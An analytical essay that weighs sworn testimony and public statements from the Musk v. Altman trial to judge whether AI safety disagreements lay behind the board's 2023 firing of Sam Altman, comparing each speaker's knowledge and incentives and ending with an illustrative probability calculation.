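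Nobody in the courtroom appears to have asked Altman directly whether safety was the rest of the reason. When Musk's lawyers sought permission that morning to ask about AI safety, Judge Gonzalez Rogers warned them that they did not want "to be held in contempt". Savitt could perhaps have drawn out a denial himself, but he had no need to raise a subject the other side couldn't pursue. So the lack of a safety denial in Altman's testimony means little.

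Molo did bring up older doubts about Altman and AGI, citing an email from the 2017 negotiations. In it, Brockman and Sutskever told Altman they didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. They wrote that his stated reasons had changed, and asked, "Is AGI your primary motivation?" Altman told the jury that he had been thinking about running for governor of California at the time. Sutskever worked with him for another six years, so the email is poor evidence of why Sutskever voted to fire Altman in 2023. It does show that he had questioned Altman's motives for wanting to lead an AGI company long before ChatGPT existed.

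Molo also raised the New Yorker investigation published the month before. According to Semafor, the article reported that some directors had taken memos by Sutskever and others as proof that Altman held humanity's future in his hands and could not be trusted with it. That is a safety disagreement in the broadest sense, but Molo used the article only as another example of Altman being called dishonest. OpenAI's lawyers objected, and the judge wanted to move on after more than ten minutes on the people who had called Altman a liar.

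### What Altman could know

Altman often suggests that he was never told why he was fired. This was true on 17 November but less so afterward. Bajekal reports that he spent a few hours over Thanksgiving, just after his return, with one of the directors who had fired him. So when he told The Verge six days later that he looked forward to learning more, he had probably heard at least one director's version. By the time he testified, the directors' depositions and much of their evidence were public. He may have been right that they were holding something back, but by then he knew about their complaints.

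How much Altman could know also depends on the kind of safety disagreement. If directors had opposed the release of a model or pressed him to slow down, they would normally have told him so, and he could confirm or deny it from memory. He did tell TIME that OpenAI's policy of releasing its systems gradually to the public had led to "multiple board conversations" as well as internal debate. But those conversations seem to date from before 2021, when several of the policy's critics left to found Anthropic. He has not described a similar argument in 2023.

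Altman was unlikely to know that the directors distrusted him, because they hid it from him. People familiar with their discussions told Bajekal that once the four had decided to fire him, they moved fast because they feared he would notice and start gathering support. If they privately thought that he was misleading them about safety reviews, or that he should not control AGI, he would have been among the last to hear. A denial from Altman would therefore be good evidence against a dispute over releases or pace, but poor evidence against these two kinds of safety disagreement.

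### Incentives in both directions

Altman had strong reasons not to let people think he had been fired over safety. He had spent much of 2023 assuring governments that OpenAI took the dangers of AI seriously, and he employed many researchers who had joined to work on those dangers. News that his own board had found him reckless would have damaged him with both groups. By 2026 it would also have helped Musk, who was accusing him of abandoning a mission to build AI safely and wanted the court to remove him. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* described the central question in the case as whether either man could be trusted to put safety ahead of money and control. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. According to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), Altman told the court that he held only an indirect interest in the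 company, through the startup incubator Y Combinator, so he had his job and reputation to protect more than a large shareholding.

But the official reason was worse for Altman with investors and customers. They can respect a chief executive who disagrees with cautious directors about how fast to move, and many would take his side. They would find it much harder to do business with someone whose own board had called him untruthful. If Altman had persuaded people that the firing was really about safety, the directors' accusation of dishonesty would have looked like a pretext. Denying that safety was the cause would have meant giving up his best alternative to the board's explanation.

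A flat denial from Altman would therefore deserve more credit than Lightcap's, because it would have gone against his own interests. Those interests also explain why he might never have made one. If he said safety was not the reason, people would ask what was, and the directors had already given an answer. Attributing the firing to "misunderstandings" suited him better than either explanation, because it implies neither recklessness nor lying. The missing denial does not show that Altman privately accepts the safety theory.

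Altman would have been harmed very little by the explanation that the directors fired him out of exaggerated fears about AI, since it involves safety but puts the fault on them. His remark in New York about stress and anxiety comes close to this explanation, and some of his supporters were much blunter. Khosla blamed the directors' "religion". Ron Conway, an investor and mentor whom Altman called soon after the firing, told TIME that the board had acted over "emotional reasons" and that the offenses were "not even close to fireable", though he didn't mention AI risk.

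These statements are weak evidence that the directors acted out of fear of AI. Altman had served with them for years and knew their views, so his guess is some evidence, but he had good reason to prefer this explanation whether or not it was true. His supporters had the same reason to prefer it and knew less about the directors' views. Some of them seem to have been willing to believe almost anything about the board that week. According to Bajekal, one investor speculated, without any basis, that a director was a Chinese spy.

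## Sworn testimony from Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati

Sutskever and Murati had supplied much of the evidence that turned the directors against Altman, while Altman himself could only infer the directors' reasons. Fortune (2026) reported Toner's testimony that a starting point for the firing was Sutskever confiding his concerns. Sutskever then cast one of the four votes to fire Altman. Murati had no vote and worked largely through Sutskever. Both gave sworn depositions before the trial in *Musk v. Altman*. The jury watched a recording of Murati's deposition on 6 May 2026, and Sutskever testified in person five days later.

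### Sutskever's memo

In his deposition on 1 October 2025, Sutskever said that he had been discussing Altman with the three independent directors when one of them, "most likely" D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever compiled a 52-page memo and sent it to only those three, using a form of disappearing email. He feared it would leak and thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". The first page said that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying", undermined his executives and pitted them against one another. When Musk's lawyer Molo asked what action he had thought appropriate, Sutskever answered, "Termination."

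Sutskever testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it had not been feasible until a series of departures left a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He was therefore already thinking about it around the time ChatGPT came out, which rules out some versions of the safety theory, those in which the Q* project or another event in the autumn of 2023 gave him the idea. A late event could still have persuaded the other directors, or persuaded him that it was time to act.

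Sutskever testified in his deposition that he spent a year thinking about the firing and collected the screenshots after the directors asked for them. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) instead makes the memo sound like the product of a long investigation. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever also sent the board a similar memo criticizing Brockman, which Musk's lawyers did not yet have when they questioned him.

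### What the memo was about

Sutskever's lawyers treated the memo as confidential and asked for the copies back after the deposition. Much of what the public knows about it comes from the passages that lawyers discussed with him.

| Part of the memo | Complaint | Did it concern safety? |
|---|---|---|
| "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB" | Altman misreported what Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, thought about a safety review | Yes |
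| "Pitting People Against Each Other" | Altman set Murati and Daniela Amodei against each other, and neither accepted nor rejected demands from Dario Amodei | Not as described |
| The episode with Jakub Pachocki | Altman told Pachocki and Sutskever conflicting things about how the company would be run | No |
| "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback" | Altman retaliated against Murati for criticizing him | No |
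| Altman's time at Y Combinator | The startup incubator pushed him out for creating chaos and setting people against each other | No |

Only one of the five passages concerns safety. The lawyers chose them from a 52-page memo that must contain much more. But Molo had the whole memo, and his client's case was that OpenAI had betrayed a mission to build AI safely. An accusation from the chief scientist that Altman was reckless with a dangerous technology would have been extremely useful to him. Its absence from the published questioning is moderate evidence that Sutskever didn't write one. Fortune reported that he did write about a loss of trust and a loss of productivity, the second of which is a management concern.

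The complaint about Dario Amodei fits the safety theory badly, because Sutskever thought Altman had been too soft on him. Amodei later left with his sister Daniela and others to co-found Anthropic, a more safety-focused rival, and this is the only part of the memo that touches on that group. While at OpenAI, Amodei had wanted to run all of its research and to have Brockman fired. Sutskever faulted Altman for not giving Amodei a clear answer, and said his overall sense was that the demands were unfair and that Altman should have rejected them outright.

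Sutskever didn't largely share Toner's views on these matters either. He called her October 2023 paper, which praised Anthropic, "a strange thing for her to do" and "not far from obviously inappropriate". He had discussed removing her from the board with Altman, and at least at one point he supported it. He and Toner both voted to fire Altman about a month later, but it is hard to see them as a faction that had agreed on safety and was waiting for a chance to remove him.

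Sutskever also does not seem to have always wanted OpenAI to slow down. In 2022 texts to Murati and others, which Heath published, he worried that OpenAI was "def not going far enough to really hurt stability", meaning Stability AI, a competitor that released its models openly. Murati, by contrast, objected to rushing a model out "at any cost" because a competitor had something similar coming. Sutskever may have become more cautious the following year, when he was co-leading the superalignment team. But he had begun thinking about Altman's removal by about the time he sent these texts asking for more competition.

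### GPT-4 Turbo and the safety board

Only one section of the memo plainly concerns safety. It is about GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI launched in November 2023. Sutskever wrote that Altman had lied to Murati about Kwon's opinion on the DSB, the internal review panel. OpenAI's lawyer Eddy asked Sutskever how he knew this. The screenshots had all come from Murati, and Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon.

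Eddy then asked whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB. "I don't know," Sutskever said. Eddy asked whether he knew if Altman had supported or opposed the review. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," Sutskever answered, though at the time he thought he did. Eddy suggested that Sutskever had since learned facts that changed his view. Sutskever said no, and that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

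Sutskever conceded a lot about how he prepared the memo, but this is much weaker evidence of whether Altman misled Murati, and Sutskever did not withdraw the accusation. Eddy established that he hadn't checked with other people named in the memo. He had taken the Y Combinator story from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it. "It didn't occur to me," he said when Eddy asked why he hadn't spoken to the people he named.

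In testimony reported by Peters (2026) in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, Murati said Altman told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the DSB. A lawyer asked whether she understood Altman to be telling the truth, and she said "No." She had checked with Kwon and found "misalignment" between the two men's accounts. To be safe, she made sure the model went through the DSB. Peters doesn't name the model, but the details match the episode in Sutskever's memo.

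By Murati's account, the review took place, and the remaining problem was a false statement about whether it was necessary. That makes the episode a case of distrust over safety procedures rather than a dispute over a release. It is unclear what the directors knew about the outcome. If they thought the model had skipped its review, they would have taken the matter more seriously than the facts warranted, and Sutskever could not have corrected them.

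Sutskever, Murati and McCauley have all now described this incident under oath, but the evidence that Altman lied still consists of Murati's word, her messages and whatever Kwon told her. Sutskever heard about it from Murati, and McCauley said that the directors had seen screenshots. Their testimony shows that the story reached the board and contributed to the decision to fire Altman, not that the story was true. "Misalignment" is also a softer word than "lying", and Altman could have misunderstood Kwon. But the board's motive depends on what the directors believed. They believed that Altman had lied about a safety review, and McCauley agreed that this was one of the reasons they fired him.

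### Whether a lawyer asked Sutskever about safety

The most widely circulated excerpt of Sutskever's deposition covers fewer than thirty of the transcript's more than 350 pages. No lawyer asks him directly, in that excerpt or in the exchange that Heath published, whether safety was the reason for the firing. Eddy came closest, asking whether Sutskever had viewed Toner and McCauley as experts in AI safety. Sutskever's lawyer objected, the lawyers argued about relevance, and Eddy moved on without getting an answer.

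Sutskever discussed who should control AGI, the subject of the broadest kind of safety disagreement. He said his view "right now" was that whoever ends up in charge of it will most likely be "very good with the way of power". He said someone people would call a saint would find it very hard to reach that position, so the choice would be "like choosing between different politicians".

A person who holds this view has little reason to single out Altman as unfit, because he expects the alternatives to be much the same. But Sutskever gave this opinion in 2025, and it doesn't settle what he thought in 2023. The words "right now" may mean that he once thought differently, and he could have become resigned after trying and failing to remove one such person. The passage is still a reason not to confidently attribute the broadest safety motive to him.

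### Sutskever at the trial

On 11 May 2026 Sutskever testified for about an hour. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that he told the jury he supported the firing because executives at OpenAI lacked "the correct information" and such an environment was not "conducive to reach any grand goal". Reuters reported what seems to be the same answer, but with the creation of safe AGI among the goals. In Wang's summary, which went further, Sutskever's concern was that Altman's behavior was not conducive to a safe environment for AI development.

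A reader looking for a safety motive would find none in WIRED's version, a trace of one in Reuters' and a fairly clear one in Wang's. In WIRED's direct quotation, the longest of the three, Sutskever complains that executives lacked correct information. If he mentioned safe AGI as one example of a grand goal, he was saying that a company run this way couldn't achieve anything ambitious. The same reasoning would apply to a company trying to cure cancer. This connects the firing to safety in that he cared about the goal, but he was not saying that Altman was dangerous.

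Sutskever did care about safety. He told the jury that the superalignment team had been doing OpenAI's most important work "for the long term". But he talked about misinformed executives, even though he now runs a company called Safe Superintelligence and had a good opportunity to present himself as the scientist who tried to stop a reckless executive. When Molo asked him in the earlier deposition why he left OpenAI in 2024, he said that he had "a big new vision" better suited to a new company, and again didn't mention safety.

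Sutskever's change of mind in 2023 also bears on his motive. Asked in the deposition why he withdrew his support for the firing, he said, "Because I thought that OpenAI would be destroyed." At the trial he said he felt he had put his life into the company. This counts somewhat against the broadest safety theory, because someone who thought Altman must not control AGI would be reluctant to give him back the laboratory most likely to build it. But by the Monday after the firing, nearly the whole staff was threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, where no nonprofit board would have had any say over him. Sutskever could have feared Altman's control of AGI and still thought Altman's return was the less bad outcome.

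### The Anthropic merger proposal

Sutskever's deposition is also the main source for a proposal that Anthropic merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Toner told the other directors about the proposal on a call on the Saturday or Sunday after the firing. Sutskever didn't know whether she had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her. The directors then held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei and at least one other person from Anthropic. Anthropic was excited by the idea but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended "extremely briefly" after they began.

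Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposal. He said the other directors were "a lot more supportive" and remembered Toner as the most supportive. At the trial he described his own view more mildly, saying he was "not excited" about merging OpenAI with another company.

The merger talks suggest that Sutskever did not want Altman out in order to let more cautious people build AGI. The Amodeis were an obvious choice for that, and he opposed them. He couldn't or wouldn't explain why ("I just didn't want to"), but his low opinion of Dario Amodei's earlier demands may be enough to explain it. People who think the firing was about safety sometimes treat the same talks as proof, since the directors were prepared to hand OpenAI to people who had left it partly over how it was run.

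Another answer shows the same difference between Sutskever and Toner. Eddy asked about Toner's remark that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances where that was true, but that at the time "the answer was definitely 'No' for me". The four directors made the same decision and gave the same reason for it, but they do not seem to have agreed on what OpenAI's mission required of them, so one director's motive is weak evidence of another's.

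### "Completely management related"

Murati told The Verge in November 2023 that the events had nothing to do with safety. In later sworn testimony quoted by Peters, she said that her criticism of Altman "is completely management related". She said she had a hard job in a complex organization and was asking him to lead with clarity and not undermine her.

In the same deposition she testified that Altman had made a false statement about a safety review. The two statements can both be true, though they seem to conflict. For example, the head of an airline might tell his chief engineer that the legal department has excused a new plane from inspection. She checks, finds that it hasn't, and has the plane inspected. Her complaint is that her boss gives her false information and she has to work around him, and it would be the same if he had misquoted the legal department about a lease. A passenger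 who heard the story would also be right to call it a safety problem.

Murati could catch a false statement by asking Kwon, whereas the directors relied on what Altman and his staff chose to tell them. An incident that was a nuisance to her could show the directors that they had no reliable way of knowing which models the company had reviewed. Her testimony is about her own concerns, so it can't be evidence that the directors' concerns were also "completely management related".

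Murati's other statements support her description of those concerns. She testified that she was worried about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). She also wrote down her complaints on 30 September 2022, long before she had reason to prepare a story for a court, in a document she apparently gave to Altman. Field quotes passages from it about "constant panic", shifting priorities and executives who learned of Altman's concerns from other people.

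Parts of that document come close to a dispute over pace. Murati wrote that OpenAI's approach was to "do-everything and do it fast", and that Altman didn't mind how the company reached a $100 million revenue target as long as it got there. The harm she described was "chaos and churn" among the staff, and she also complained that doing what users wanted was not in OpenAI's DNA. She appears to have wanted a better-run company, with fewer projects and more attention to its customers, though an outsider could read her remarks as a protest against putting sales before safety.

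### "Hand on agi"

A text Murati sent Altman during the crisis suggests otherwise. After he asked whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter, she wrote that the directors didn't want his "hand on agi". According to Field, the text was among 78 messages the two exchanged between early Sunday evening and Monday morning.

The message matters because Murati sent it within hours of hearing the directors explain their reasons, before Musk had sued and before the new board had hired anyone to investigate. A deposition two years later relies on memories shaped by everything the witness has since read, said and discussed with lawyers. Murati was also writing privately to someone who would have wanted to know the truth. No other public evidence from that weekend connects the directors' distrust of Altman so directly to AGI.

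The phrase is only three words long and comes from a hurried message. Field quotes it inside a paraphrase, so Murati's exact sentence is unclear, and she may have been condensing an hour of talk about candor and oversight into words Altman would understand.

The message is also limited evidence of why the directors fired Altman. He had asked about the letter, so Murati was explaining why a threat of mass resignation wouldn't move them. She was giving their reason for refusing to take him back on Sunday, which they may have come to hold more strongly over a weekend in which he rallied the staff and investors against them. Their reasons for firing him on Friday could have been more ordinary.

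Murati also had a motive to choose that phrase. She had given the directors many of their complaints, but her approach to them became public only in March 2024, when Isaac (2024) reported it in the New York Times. In November 2023 she was texting Altman as an ally. Saying that the board feared his control of AGI drew less attention to the screenshots she had supplied than saying that it thought he mistreated his executives would have. Nothing shows that she chose her words for this purpose, and the directors may well have said what she reported, but her message may not have been frank even though it was private.

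Taken at face value, the text does not conflict with her deposition, because the text described what the directors wanted and the deposition described what she had complained about. Directors responsible for a mission to build safe AGI could have treated complaints about management as a reason to keep Altman away from it. The text is decent evidence that at least some directors were talking this way by Sunday night, but it doesn't show how many were, or whether they had the thought before the firing.

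### What Sutskever and Murati stood to gain

Sutskever's vested OpenAI shares were worth about $4 billion when he voted to fire Altman, according to Heath. Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026) reported that he put the value at about $7 billion at the time of the trial. In his earlier deposition, his lawyer told him not to say what the stake was worth. He said he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees, because he didn't know who else it would be.

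A verdict for Musk could have undone the corporate structure that gave those shares their value, so Sutskever had reason to help OpenAI and to avoid damaging its chief executive. Musk's lawyers cited this when they asked to treat him as a hostile witness, which would have let them ask him leading questions. The judge refused but gave both sides some extra leeway. Sutskever's confirmation that he had accused Altman of a pattern of lying deserves more credit because it went against his financial interest. His failure to mention recklessness about safety should carry less weight, since such a charge could have hurt the company. But he had also led an attempt to remove Altman that nearly destroyed OpenAI, and he would naturally want to show that he had good reason.

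Murati's interests are harder to weigh. She left OpenAI in 2024 and founded a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab, which could gain from anything that harmed Altman's reputation. But if that had motivated her, "completely management related" was an odd thing to say, because a safety accusation would have hurt him more. She had also been responsible for OpenAI's technology. If she had said that its models were being released unsafely, lawyers would have asked what she had done about it, though she had already addressed that question by testifying that she put the model through review.

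Her change of side in 2023 is the more serious problem. She passed complaints to Sutskever and the directors, agreed to be interim chief executive, and within days was the first to sign the letter demanding Altman's return. She testified that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive, and that she pressed the board for a fuller justification because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". But Sutskever told the jury that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". Both accounts could be true if she discussed the idea without supporting it, or changed her mind once she saw the consequences. Still, describing her concerns as purely about management makes her look like the executive she would now prefer to have been, one who wanted her boss to improve.

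### What the oath adds

An oath is most useful for facts that someone else can check. When Murati testified that Kwon's account differed from Altman's, a false answer would have been risky because she knew that OpenAI's lawyers could ask Kwon. Her phrase "completely management related" describes her own thoughts, so nobody could prove it false. The same is true of Sutskever's remark about grand goals. In theory, witnesses who lie about motives can be punished for perjury, but in practice they have almost as much freedom as in an interview.

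Sworn testimony also depends on memory. Two years after the firing, Sutskever couldn't recall what D'Angelo had said when he asked for the memo, whether he had shown Murati the final version, or how Toner had criticized OpenAI in the paper he found inappropriate. He better remembered what he had written down. This is another reason to prefer the memo and the texts to later explanations of them, at least where the two differ.

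Witnesses also answer only the questions that lawyers ask. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) quotes Judge Gonzalez Rogers saying that the trial "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe". Lawyers on both sides had more to gain from asking about honesty than from asking what each director thought about AI risk.

The judge had narrowed the subject further a month before the trial, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026). She allowed witnesses to testify that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about the firing, but not to describe the WilmerHale investigation, and she saw no basis for admitting the press release about its findings. Musk had asked her to exclude all of this evidence. The order thus kept the most formal denial of a safety motive from the jury and left lawyers no reason to test it by cross-examining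 the people behind it. She also excluded parts of McCauley's deposition that quoted a *Wall Street Journal* article about the firing, and posts in which a former executive explained his resignation. She did allow questions about the *Economist* article by Toner and McCauley, because it was their own writing.

Musk presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission, and Axios reported that his lawyers used Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility. Their case was stronger if the jury connected Altman's lies to that mission, which is why the list of incidents put to McCauley included so many safety reviews. OpenAI's lawyers did not argue that AGI was harmless, but according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), William Savitt suggested while questioning Musk that his worries about safety grew whenever someone else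 was in charge.

OpenAI was better off if management quarrels and a careless board explained the firing. Eddy asked Sutskever how often Toner and McCauley came to the office, where they lived, and whether anyone had spoken to the people named in his memo. He gave her much of what she wanted, saying that the process was rushed and the board inexperienced. At the trial he added that the directors had accepted "legal advice that wasn't very good". These answers cast doubt on the directors' judgment but give little evidence of their motive, because people can act hastily over either a dangerous technology or a bad manager.

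Eddy's questions sometimes undercut the management explanation. She asked about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and about the marriage of Anthropic's Daniela Amodei to Holden Karnofsky, who Sutskever believed was linked to the foundation. She was presumably suggesting that Toner favored a competitor. But Anthropic differed from OpenAI mainly in its emphasis on safety, so a jury that accepted the suggestion would have been more inclined to think that ideas about safety had influenced Toner's vote. Sutskever knew only vaguely of the connections, and his answers did not establish that they had affected anyone's decision.

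## Comparing the speakers: knowledge, wording and incentives

The people who have explained the firing differ widely in what they knew and what they risked by saying something false. The table compares them, and its third column abbreviates the four kinds of safety disagreement as "release", "pace", "procedures" and "control" (of AGI).

| Speaker | How the speaker knew | Safety disagreement denied | Main incentive | Cost of a false statement |
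|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brad Lightcap | Second-hand, from directors | Release; probably pace; procedures if taken literally | Calm staff, customers and investors | Embarrassment |
| Emmett Shear | Second-hand, from directors | Release | Keep staff from leaving | Embarrassment |
| Helen Toner | First-hand | Pace; "AI safety" generally, in a paraphrased interview | Rebut the charge of an ideological coup (2023); argue for regulation (2024) | Contradiction by other directors; perjury in her deposition |
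| Tasha McCauley | First-hand | None | Argue for regulation | Perjury in her deposition |
| Adam D'Angelo | First-hand | None in his own words | Keep working with Altman | Slight, since he has said so little |
| Ilya Sutskever | First-hand | None flatly | Protect his shares; justify his vote | Perjury |
| Mira Murati | First-hand on her own complaints, second-hand on the board's reasons | All four, if her 2023 remark is taken literally; under oath, only that her own complaints went beyond management | Play down her part in the firing | Embarrassment in 2023; perjury in her deposition |
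| Bret Taylor and Larry Summers | Second-hand, from lawyers who interviewed directors | Release and pace | Justify Altman's return | Contradiction by former directors; possible claims by investors |
| Sam Altman | Mostly second-hand | None flatly | Avoid looking either reckless or dishonest | Perjury in his testimony |

The directors who voted to fire Altman knew the most about the reasons and have denied the least. Of the four, only Toner appears to have publicly denied a safety motive in her own name, and the only denial available in her own words is about pace. The broadest denials came from Lightcap and Murati, who were speaking for a company in crisis. Nobody has specifically denied that the directors doubted whether Altman should control AGI, but hardly anyone seems to have been asked about it.

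### Why a vague reason was safer

Altman is a public figure, so to win a defamation case in the United States he would have to prove that someone made a false statement of fact about him while knowing it was false or seriously doubting it was true. "Not consistently candid" would be hard to challenge because it has no date or subject, and a court might treat it as the directors' opinion. A claim that Altman lied about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review would be easier to challenge, because a lawyer could question Jason Kwon, whose view Altman had supposedly misreported. The directors might well have won such a case, but it could have taken years, and much of their evidence came from Murati, who had changed sides within days.

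The law therefore made some explanations riskier than others. If the directors distrusted what Altman told them about safety reviews, they couldn't say so without accusing him of a particular falsehood. But saying that a chief executive wants to move faster than his board does isn't defamatory. If the directors had fired Altman over the pace of development, they could have said so that Friday at little legal risk, and it would have been a more dignified explanation than the one they gave. Fear of a lawsuit can explain their silence about safety reviews, but it wouldn't explain hiding a dispute over pace, which makes Toner's denial of such a dispute more believable.

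Ordinary companies face similar risks. *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* (2025), a study by exechange, which tracks chief executives' departures, notes that employment contracts often list dishonesty as a ground for dismissal "for cause". But boards seldom attempt such dismissals, because the standard of proof is usually strict and the risk of litigation considerable. Public companies must briefly describe the circumstances when they remove a director for cause, or when a director leaves over a disagreement about the company's operations or policies. OpenAI was private, so this rule did not require it to explain why Altman and Brockman had left the board.

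The directors also had duties to OpenAI. A director normally has to keep the board's discussions confidential, even after leaving, and must act in good faith for the organization's purposes. Confidentiality gave them a good reason to share few details. But they had little reason to deny a safety motive for fear of breaching the duty of good faith, because that duty was to a mission of building safe AGI. They would have had more to fear from being accused of acting carelessly, on thin evidence, than of caring too much about safety.

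Sutskever thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal costs, as companies usually do for current and former directors and executives who are sued or questioned about their work. This arrangement probably puts only weak pressure on a witness to avoid criticizing the company. The right to payment generally comes from a contract or the company's bylaws, so the company can't simply withdraw it from an unhelpful witness, and the lawyers owe their loyalty to the witness. Sutskever still confirmed that he had accused Altman of a pattern of lying.

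### Shares, a regulator and exit agreements

When the board fired Altman, OpenAI's employees were about to sell some of their shares to investors at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. The sale was in doubt until he came back. Anyone with shares to sell had a reason to say whatever would restore confidence in the company, and so to help Altman return and insist that nothing was wrong with the technology. Lightcap and Murati had this incentive if they held shares, as executives usually do. According to Fan and Nguyen, the first three names on the employees' letter demanding Altman's return are Murati's, Lightcap's and Kwon's, in that order. So within two days of telling staff that safety had nothing to do with the firing, Lightcap was threatening to quit unless the board resigned.

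The independent directors held no equity in OpenAI, as the board noted when it announced the firing. The share sale therefore can't have influenced Toner's denial of a dispute over pace, and it can't explain why McCauley and D'Angelo issued no denial.

OpenAI also had a regulatory reason to choose its words carefully. At the end of February 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was examining whether OpenAI had misled its investors. In its summary of the WilmerHale review, published about a week later, the new board's special committee wrote that the firing had not arisen from concerns about the company's statements to investors, which was the issue the SEC was examining.

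The SEC's inquiry made a reassuring finding more valuable to OpenAI, but it also made a false one riskier, because the SEC could demand the underlying documents. That risk was probably greater for what the committee wrote about investors than for what it wrote about safety, since the SEC had no special interest in how OpenAI reviewed its models. But investors would also have had grounds to complain if OpenAI had told them that product safety wasn't the problem while holding documents that proved it was. This risk is another reason to believe the finding in its narrow sense.

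People often cite OpenAI's exit agreements as a reason to distrust anything its insiders have said. Until May 2024, the company asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After the press revealed the terms that month, OpenAI said it would release former employees from the promise unless the company had made the same promise in return. The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI* quotes Jacob Hilton, a former employee, who credited the company for the change but said that staff might still fear "being fired and sued for damages". U.S. senators later asked whether OpenAI followed the anti-retaliation rules it imposed on its suppliers.

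These agreements explain very few of the denials. Toner and McCauley were not employees and had no shares to lose. Lightcap and Murati were still working at OpenAI when they said safety wasn't involved, so they had not yet signed. Sutskever left in the month OpenAI dropped the terms, and Murati left later. The agreements forbade criticism but did not require false denials, and they would not have excused a witness from answering truthfully under oath.

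Financial incentives matter more for the people who said nothing. Between the firing and May 2024, a former safety researcher who knew that Altman had misreported a review would have risked a great deal of money by saying so, so the lack of contradiction in those six months is weak support for the denials. It has become better support since then, because many former employees have criticized OpenAI's approach to safety and none appears to have said that the board fired Altman over a dangerous release.

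### How often companies give the real reason

Researchers who study dismissals of chief executives haven't established how often the announced reason is the real one, because they would need another source for the real reason, and the directors who know it seldom talk. But they can measure how often a departure that a company presents as voluntary looks forced.

Gentry, Harrison and colleagues (2021), in *A database of CEO turnover and dismissal in S&P 1500 firms, 2000–2018*, sorted 4,141 departures from large US companies into eight categories. Their coders read news coverage and regulatory filings about each departure and counted it as voluntary unless they found enough evidence that it wasn't. They classed 870 as dismissals for poor job performance and 153 as dismissals over personal conduct, such as breaking company policy, which together make up about a quarter of the total. Another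 coder independently classified 200 of the cases and matched the original results 87% of the time.

Gentry and colleagues also compared their data with three datasets from other researchers' published work. These datasets differed on whether a departure was a dismissal in 10 to 25% of cases. One recorded Ray Irani's exit from Occidental Petroleum as voluntary because he was 75 and stayed on as chairman, but Gentry and colleagues concluded that large investors had forced a negotiated departure. Experts who can't agree from the same press reports whether a board fired someone are unlikely to agree on why. Gentry and colleagues' *Open Sourced Database for CEO Dismissal 1992-2023* (2021, updated October 2024) extends the data to the year of Altman's firing, but it covers listed companies, and OpenAI wasn't listed.

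Newer studies have found similar results. *What Does CEO Turnover Data Tell Us About Succession Planning?* (Larcker, Tayan and Watts, 2022) examined 1,399 departures using scores from exechange, which rates the pressure on a departing chief executive from 0 to 10. "Retired", "resigned" and "stepped down" each covered a wide range of scores, and only words like "terminated" or "removed" clearly indicated a forced exit. In its own study of 2,705 departures from 2017 to 2025, exechange judged that about a third of the chief executives had been forced out. Nearly 31% of the announcements gave no reason.

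A company can also deny a disagreement in writing while it is firing someone. In August 2024 Starbucks announced that its chief executive, Laxman Narasimhan, was "stepping down". The next day it stated in a filing that his departure was a termination without cause and was "not related to any disagreement" with the company. The denial may have been technically true, but it did not explain to investors why the board wanted him gone.

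Companies normally soften the reason for a firing to protect the departing executive and avoid a lawsuit. OpenAI's directors instead said openly that they had fired Altman and gave a reason that damaged him. The research therefore gives little reason to doubt their explanation that he had not been candid, which was harsher than it needed to be. It gives more reason to be wary of the gentler language that came later, when Lightcap wrote of a "breakdown in communication" and the committee of a loss of trust. In both cases the company wanted to keep Altman or had already taken him back.

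### An illustrative calculation

The following numbers are invented to show how to reason about how much a denial should change anyone's mind. They are not estimates of what happened at OpenAI.

Suppose a reader starts at even odds that a safety dispute caused the firing. Suppose also that an insider would deny it 90% of the time if there had been no such dispute and 60% of the time if there had been one, because insiders have reasons to deny it either way. Among 200 companies in this position, half of them with a dispute, insiders would deny it at 60 of the 100 companies with a dispute and 90 of the 100 without one. Of the 150 companies with a denial, 60 had a dispute, so a single denial lowers the chance from 50% to 40%.

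If three insiders each know the facts independently, all three would issue denials in about 22 of the 100 companies with a dispute (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) and in about 73 of the 100 without one (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Three denials would therefore lower the chance of a dispute to about 23%. But if the second and third insiders are only repeating the first, their denials add no evidence, and the chance stays at 40%.

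The reader's prior belief also matters. Someone who began 80% sure that a safety dispute caused the firing, perhaps because of Toner's and Sutskever's known views, would still be 73% sure after one denial and 54% sure after three independent ones.

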